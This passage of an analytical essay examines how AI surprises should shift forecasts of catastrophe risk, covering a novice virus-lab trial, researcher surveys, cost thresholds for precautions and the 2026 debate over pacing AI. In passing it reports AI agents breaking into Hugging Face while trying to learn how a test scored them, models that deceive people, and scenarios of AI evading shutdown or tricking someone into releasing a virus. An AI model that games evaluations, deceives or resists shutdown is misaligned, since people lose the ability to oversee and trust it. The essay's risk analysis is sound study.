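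The experts put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI passed the test in early 2026. Under the expected-update rule, the 0.3% has to be an average of the risk if AI passes by then and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by the chance of each. An expert who gave both figures must therefore have put the chance of a pass at 20% or less, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

The experts should not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now that AI has passed the test. An expert who imagined AI passing it so soon may also have imagined AI advancing quickly in every other way, including at practical laboratory work. The test result alone is weaker evidence than such broad progress would have been.

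Safeguards could also keep the risk down. If AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert would have put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

Forecasters do not seem to have raised their estimates fivefold. Some months after o3 passed the test, the institute asked 77 forecasters about nearly the same risk, and the median was again 0.3%. This group had a larger share of superforecasters than the first, and some of its members may not have heard about o3's score. But the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimates.

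### The laboratory trial

Those 77 forecasters also predicted the result of an experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of the participants access to the leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals probably had little effect on the result.

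The main measure was how many people completed the three most important tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so, or 5.2%, and five of the 76 without it, or 6.6%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare this with the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
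| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that the trial was a weak test of whether AI helps at all. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. But the trial was a strong test of the forecasts. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have been expected to finish, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million.

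Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The virologists greatly overestimated how well beginners would do, but their median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is close to this estimate. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the chance of success.

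AI gave more help with the early stages of the work. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher success rate. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference slightly too small to be statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. With more time, some of this progress might have led to finished work.

A real attempt to make a dangerous virus would be harder than the trial in some ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into a single project. But a real attempt could last longer than eight weeks and use better models. For reasons like these, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do.

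### Why a high test score may not help a beginner

AI can score much higher on a test than forecasters expected and still have a much smaller practical effect than they expected. Beginners do gain a lot from AI when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as beginners without it. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were not using the models' full abilities.

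Much of this advantage seems to disappear in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, whereas the experts who write benchmark questions know what matters. On one of the laboratory tasks, the models often got important details wrong, and participants with AI asked for the right materials no more often than the others. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

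As the weeks passed, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People without access to a new technology may overestimate it for longer than people who are using it.

Even perfect advice has a limited effect if something else is stopping people. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes biological knowledge as only one part of a chain that leads to harm. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the steps are independent. If people already get through one step 80% of the time, AI help with that step can multiply their overall chance of success by at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If a step stops 99 people in 100, help with it could multiply their chance by up to 100. Identifying the steps that hold people back takes evidence beyond benchmark scores, which can only show which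 steps AI is good at.

Researchers disagree about how much this protects the world from more advanced AI. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the model (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told the same outlet that a much more intelligent AI system could trick a person into making a virus and releasing it. The trial provides little evidence about Larsen's scenario, because the person tricked could be a skilled biologist.

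### How the trial changed estimates of risk

Three months after their first answers, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. They estimated the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

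This is a small change after such a large error, but it fits the forecasters' estimates for hypothetical results. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of beginners with AI completed the main tasks in a later trial, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold increase in the success rate therefore raised the estimated risk only about fourfold. The risk also includes accidents at ordinary laboratories and attacks by trained people, neither of which involves beginners.

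The forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave a 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range after one small trial with models that were already out of date. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, although Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents the 2025 results as a baseline for future trials. A much higher success rate would be a surprise in the usual direction, because the forecasts would again have been too low.

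The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* calls the trial important but argues that beginners are probably the wrong people to study if the concern is human extinction. Trained biologists already have the practical skills that the participants lacked, so better advice might help them more. No comparable laboratory trial of trained biologists seems to exist. The fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is therefore a reasonable response to the results for beginners, but it reflects almost no change in the danger from experts.

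### Whether accurate forecasters are more worried

If surprises about AI are evidence about its dangers, the people who forecast AI best should be worth listening to about risk. The 2022 tournament was partly meant to find out what such people believed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, and that none of the correlations was statistically significant.

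A real relationship could still be hidden by luck. A forecaster's score over a few dozen questions depends partly on skill and partly on chance, and chance weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation, a true correlation of 0.2 will look like 0.1. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament would probably have missed it. Also, most of the resolved questions were about other subjects, such as energy and weapons, and people who forecast those well may have no special insight into AI.

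Comparing groups instead of individuals gives a different result, because the group that was less wrong about AI was also more worried. Experts had forecast AI's test results better than superforecasters had, and the AI experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters, as Grace and colleagues report. But two groups make a very small sample, and experts may have gone into the field because they already expected a lot from AI.

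The biology trial provides weak evidence in the other direction. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who forecast its results most accurately. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% before they learned the results, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The institute considered the difference small, and individual estimates in both groups varied by a factor of more than 50.

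These findings are compatible, because someone who expects a lot from AI will tend to do well on questions about benchmarks and badly on questions about how much it helps beginners in a laboratory. Whether the accurate forecasters are also the worried ones may therefore depend on which questions the organisers ask.

### Earlier dates and steady estimates of extinction

AI researchers have come to expect faster progress without becoming more pessimistic. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, and the share of researchers who put the probability at 10% or more fell from 48% to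 38%.

This is partly because the question asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point, so an earlier date would raise the answer only if they thought earlier machines would be more dangerous. Without the assumption that the machines will exist, an earlier date brings the same risk closer. Multiplying the 50% chance of such machines by the 5% risk gives a 2.5% risk from machines built by 2060 on the 2022 answers, and by 2047 on the 2023 answers.

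Many people involved in the argument from surprise think advanced AI is more dangerous if it arrives sooner, because society will be less prepared. If the researchers had agreed, their risk estimates should have gone up. They may have disagreed, or seen something reassuring that year, such as chatbots that mostly did as users asked. People also tend to give round numbers, so a median of 5% can hide small changes. The fall in the mean suggests that any hidden change was probably downwards.

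Support for safety research did not track changes in the expected date either. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while the expected date moved by only a year. In 2023, after the date had moved by 13 years, the share was 70%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a fourth survey in 2024. The Czech technology site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports some of its results, which came out in September 2026. Among 1,489 researchers, the median probability of AI causing human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18%. This may not be an increase, because the 2023 survey had three similar questions, with medians of 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

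### What would bring the two sides together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over the project, the concerned group's median estimate of that risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

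One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to a question of this quality would, on average, close the 20-percentage-point gap by about one point.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a striking discovery might make so little difference:

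| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find the abilities by 2030 | 80% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 21% | 0.21% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 16% | 0.06% |
| Risk of catastrophe today | 20% | 0.12% |

If testers find the abilities, the sceptic's estimate nearly doubles, but the gap between the two estimates grows from 19.9 points to 20.8. If testers don't find them, the gap shrinks to 15.9. Someone who gives the discovery a 60% chance should therefore expect a gap of about 18.8 points, roughly 5% smaller than today's.

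Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were poor tests for the real participants too. Both sides already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

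The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. A record AI score in mathematics is not much evidence for either view.

The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 come closer to such a demonstration than any benchmark does. But Smartmania reports that the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to find out how a test scored them. People can therefore still disagree about whether the attack was a sign of worse to come.

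A commenter on the institute's summary thought that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. The point would be stronger if those records were about AI, but superforecasters had done worse than the experts on that subject. Still, none of their wrong forecasts was about whether powerful AI would harm people, and nobody has a forecasting record on that question.

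The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered more kinds of harm and more time. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Many sceptics also thought their own estimates of existential catastrophe were worryingly high.

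### When the argument for a low risk fails

A surprise can matter more to someone with a very low estimate if it shows that the reasoning behind the estimate was wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, this is only the chance if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

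P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the probability the expert calculated, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the expert made a mistake.

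Serious mistakes are not so rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. One safety study for a particle accelerator put the yearly risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion. The calculation took about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The accelerator had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in the safety case.

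The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a sceptic argues that AI will improve too slowly to carry out long projects on its own before 2040, and concludes that the risk of catastrophe by then is 0.01%. The sceptic is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the risk would be 2% if it is not. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.11%

AI then does something that had a 3% chance if the argument was sound and a 30% chance if it was not. The odds that the argument is sound fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, so its probability falls from 95% to 65.5%. The overall risk is now

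0.655 × 0.01% + 0.345 × 2% = 0.70%

The estimate has risen more than sixfold, although the sceptic has learned nothing new about how AI might cause harm.

The obvious objection is that the 2% is a guess. The result depends almost entirely on it:

| Risk if the argument is unsound | Overall risk before the surprise | Overall risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.015% | 0.041% |
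| 2% | 0.11% | 0.70% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

In the first row, the surprise makes no difference. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, as the accelerator's safety case did. When the two researchers corrected its flaw, they still found a yearly risk of less than one in a trillion.

Ord and colleagues agree that the risk if the argument is unsound is the hardest number to estimate. They suggest asking how low it would have to be for the overall risk to be acceptable. If the sceptic wants to keep the overall risk below 0.1%, it can be as high as 1.8% before the surprise, but only 0.27% after it. The sceptic then needs a separate reason to believe the risk is that low, because the original argument can't support that figure.

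*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough estimates of this kind by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against its launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch. This is a good reason to use a rough number when a decision can't wait, but it doesn't help us choose between 0.1% and 20%. In the table, that choice changes the final answer by a factor of about 170.

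The formula also has little effect on estimates that are already substantial. A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed can greatly change an estimate of one in a billion but barely affects an estimate of 5%. If an argument implies a very high risk, doubt about it lowers the estimate. For example, someone who expected AI to turn many beginners into capable virologists by 2025 should have become less confident in that reasoning after Active Site's trial.

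A failed forecast weakens an argument only if the argument depended on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on people being slow to put AI to use, so a record benchmark score barely affects it. A sceptic whose argument depends on beginners lacking laboratory skill can also ignore the score, but would have to reconsider if a quarter of them succeeded in the next trial.

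## When a risk estimate justifies attention

The sceptic's estimate of the risk rose about sixfold, from 0.11% to 0.70%, but the sceptic may have no reason to act differently. Whether a risk deserves attention depends on what can be done about it as well as how high it is. House fires are rare, yet most homes should have a smoke alarm, because alarms are cheap and effective. If astronomers found that an exploding star would destroy the Earth next week, the risk would be 100%, but attention would not lower it.

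### The threshold rule

A measure against some harm is worth taking if

probability of the harm × damage the measure would prevent > cost of the measure

A precaution pays for itself if the probability of harm reaches a threshold, which is the precaution's cost divided by the damage it would prevent. A $20 smoke alarm that would prevent $10,000 of damage in a fire has a threshold of 0.2%. A new estimate changes the right decision only if it crosses the threshold. A family that raises its estimate of the chance of a fire from 1% to 2% should own an alarm, but it should have owned one before the change too, because both estimates are above 0.2%.

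Some measures against AI catastrophe cost far more than others, so it takes a higher risk to justify them. The figures below are invented and assume a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly the world's annual economic output.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI models and incidents | $1 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
| Safety research | $10 billion | 5% | 0.2% |
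| Regulation | $100 billion | 10% | 1% |
| Slowing development | $600 billion | 20% | 3% |

In an earlier example, a surprise raised a person's risk estimate from 2.6% to 3.8%. Monitoring, research and regulation were already worth paying for at 2.6%, so the surprise could change only the decision about slowing development. The three cheaper measures would together remove about 15% of the risk, leaving 3.2%, which is just above the 3% threshold at which slowing development is worthwhile. If slowing development cost twice as much, its threshold would be 6% and the surprise would not change that decision either.

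The sceptic whose estimate rose from 0.11% to 0.70% crosses a different threshold, the one for research. Someone who already put the risk at 11.6% crosses no threshold, because all four measures were worthwhile before the surprise.

The thresholds also depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it did ten times as much damage, each threshold would be a tenth as high, and slowing development would be worthwhile at 0.3%. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights.

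A bar that low makes sense for investigating a risk, which takes few resources, but not for every response to it. Removing a one-in-10-million chance of losing $100 trillion is worth only $10 million. Price also considers the objection that people could demand any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That is true of most AI researchers' estimates, though not of Thorstad's one in five million.

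A measure meant to reduce a risk can also increase it. If slowing down let a less careful developer take the lead, the risk might rise, and then even a very high estimate of the risk would not justify slowing down.

### Learning from dramatic events

Scott Alexander argued in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) that most shocking news should change people's plans very little. One of his examples is whether the covid virus escaped from a laboratory. Suppose that before the pandemic, someone thought the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic was equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade. Their overall estimate would have been a little over 20%. If they then learned that covid came from a laboratory, the odds of the higher rate would rise to 3.3 to 1, and their estimate for the next decade would rise to about 27.5%. If they learned that it did not, their estimate would fall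 to about 20%.

Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at a 27.5% risk should probably also ban it at 20%. The origin of covid should affect the decision only for people whose threshold lies between those figures.

Alexander treats the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 the same way. Planners could have used the record of smaller attacks to estimate that an enormous one would happen about once every fifty years, set their spending accordingly, and kept to that plan when one happened.

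He allows several exceptions. A dramatic event may remind people to revise an estimate they have neglected for years, or it may expose a flaw in their understanding of the world. They may also have thought such an event so unlikely that a single case should change their estimate. For example, anyone who learned that King Charles was secretly a lizard-like alien should become less sure that Joe Biden is human.

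Some AI surprises exposed flaws in forecasting. The growth of effective compute revealed a flaw in Cotra's 2020 model, and the superforecasters' repeated underestimates of benchmark scores suggest a flaw in their methods. But people who had been extrapolating Epoch's index had little reason to change their minds after GPT-5.

AI progress also differs from most of Alexander's examples, which recur at a fairly steady rate. After a hundred mass shootings, one more adds little evidence about how often they happen, and the following year may be quiet. An AI ability does not go away, and developers build on it. Someone who expected that ability in 2030 and sees it in 2026 may have to move up their dates for everything they expected to follow it.

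One of Alexander's readers objected that his argument assumes people's earlier estimates were roughly right, which is doubtful for risks they had never thought much about. A startling AI model may prompt these people to make their first serious estimate. It may differ greatly from their earlier one, but most of the difference should come from evidence that was available all along.

### Getting people to act together

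Alexander thinks dramatic events matter most because they help people coordinate. He writes that many people in Hollywood knew powerful men there abused women, and some knew about the producer Harvey Weinstein. They learned little from the public allegations against him in 2017. But the allegations became common knowledge, so people who wanted to act could expect others to support them, and the #MeToo movement followed.

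A frightening incident can lower the level of risk at which a measure is worth taking, without changing anyone's estimate of that risk. An AI company that slows down alone may mostly lose customers to its rivals, but if the rivals slow down too, the same sacrifice removes more of the risk. An incident that persuades each company the others are ready to act can therefore make slowing down worthwhile, even for people who fully expected the incident.

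Alexander calls this use of drama a necessary evil. He would prefer people to decide on a policy beforehand and stick to it, because support that comes from a shock may last only a few weeks.

### The costs of acting on surprise

People who learn too much from one event may make the opposite mistake next time. Alexander's example is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by one of its major donors, collapsed in 2022, critics told the movement to denounce deceptive executives early and to insist on strong boards. A year later, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and soon had to take him back. This time the lessons were to have firm proof before accusing an executive and to beware of overly strong boards.

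He also thinks the invasion of Iraq was an overreaction to the 2001 attacks, and notes that terrorism afterwards continued at about the same rate as before. Some of his readers replied that the new security measures may have prevented attacks. Precautions are generally hard to judge because the feared event can fail to happen whether or not the precaution was needed.

False alarms also reduce trust. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024), Alexander defends people who give repeated warnings. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that a warning that something *might* happen now isn't proved wrong when it doesn't happen.

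The safe doses are still some evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten possible doses, and the doctor is 90% sure that the drug becomes fatal at one of them, with each equally likely to be the first fatal dose.

| Doses taken safely | Chance that any remaining dose is fatal | Chance that the next dose is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

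The doctor should become less sure that the drug is dangerous, but more worried about the next dose. Someone who fears that AI will become catastrophic at some level of ability could reason the same way after each harmless model. But the doctor should become much more worried only if few doses are left. If the first fatal dose could be any of a thousand, five safe ones would hardly change the chance that the next one kills.

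Repeated warnings can be logical, as Alexander argues, and still be poorly received. Under the threshold rule, many justified alarms will be false. If slowing development is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 3%, people who act at just over 3% will find about 97 times in 100 that no catastrophe was coming. As Price notes, hospitals accept this trade-off and treat many patients for possible heart attacks that turn out to be something else. The public may be less patient with AI researchers. If a warning includes a probability, others can at least check the forecaster's calibration.

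Another objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

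Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's threat to human survival, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style, so that differences in the answers would come from the content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

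The headlines about survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave some support to the objection, because people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That fall was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

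In the third experiment, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The forum post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* cites the results as an example of a wider pattern in which one worry about AI tends to add to another. But five headlines are limited exposure, and concern about two risks can grow together more easily than the budgets for addressing them. A legislature that spends a month on catastrophic risk has a month less for deepfakes, and the experiments did not test that tradeoff.

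Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public involvement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble connecting the threat to their own lives. They say concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, which is the most expensive kind of measure. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers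 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Both reasons can apply even if nobody made a bad forecast. Like Hinton, Amodei extrapolated from the current pace of progress, and he added direct evidence of dangerous behaviour. He also gave no probability for his worry about the next year, so its accuracy will be hard to score.

He had changed his mind about the benefit of slowing down as well as the danger. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. Under the threshold rule, a smaller risk is enough to justify slowing down when the extra time would remove more of it.

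Amodei proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. In an essay three months earlier, Amodei had called for regulation, and Anthropic had published a proposal for a law on testing models. He thus backed less burdensome measures before proposing limits on the pace of development.

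OpenAI's Altman supported the essay and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk also supported it, but doubted that research would slow down and thought companies could only hold back releases, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expected the essay to be well received because a public resignation from Anthropic and the year's break-ins had prepared people for it. Alexander describes this kind of help with coordination. Alberto also mentions the view that the essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

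Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that each company had the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and faced significant liability if its models caused harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that he also expected users to abandon AI agents that did not follow their instructions.

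Zuckerberg mainly disputed the last step of the argument, that a higher risk calls for more action. He did not deny that progress was fast, and he warned against racing towards AI that improves itself. His case is strong for ordinary harms, because companies that cause them lose customers and face lawsuits, which gives them a reason to be careful. It is weak for catastrophes, because that incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

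Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disputed an earlier step in the argument, that more capable AI means a higher risk. He argued that safety is an engineering problem and that people can control AI because they build it, so there is less need for new regulation or a slowdown (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026)). The break-ins count against his claim that people can control the AI they build, because the agents' builders failed to control them.

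President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. His objection is about what the United States would lose by slowing down, so it would still apply even if he accepted Amodei's estimate of the danger. Amodei also wants to keep China from overtaking the United States, and supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The two men therefore differ over whether the United States can slow down and keep its lead. Further surprises about what AI can do will not settle that disagreement, and might make each man more certain of his position.

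Less demanding measures drew more agreement. Zuckerberg supports independent evaluators. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord that included outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026).

Amodei made his proposal more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, rather than being a fixed probability. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. It would let regulators block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, though he gave no figures for those levels. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90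 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei said was not a response to any incident.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's own waiting period of 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Six waits of 60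 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, but even that may overstate the delay, because a company could keep using its previous model for research while it waited.

People also disagree about how much would be lost by slowing down. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today (*The Pacing of the Frontier*). This would delay new medicines and other benefits less than a halt would. Amodei has a personal reason to consider such delays, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

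Other critics doubt that extra time would remove much of the risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. If he is wrong, a slowdown might only postpone a catastrophe, and would be hard to justify however high the risk. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a law to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would sacrifice far more than a slowdown, so justifying one requires either a much higher estimate of the risk or good reason to think a ban would remove most of the risk.
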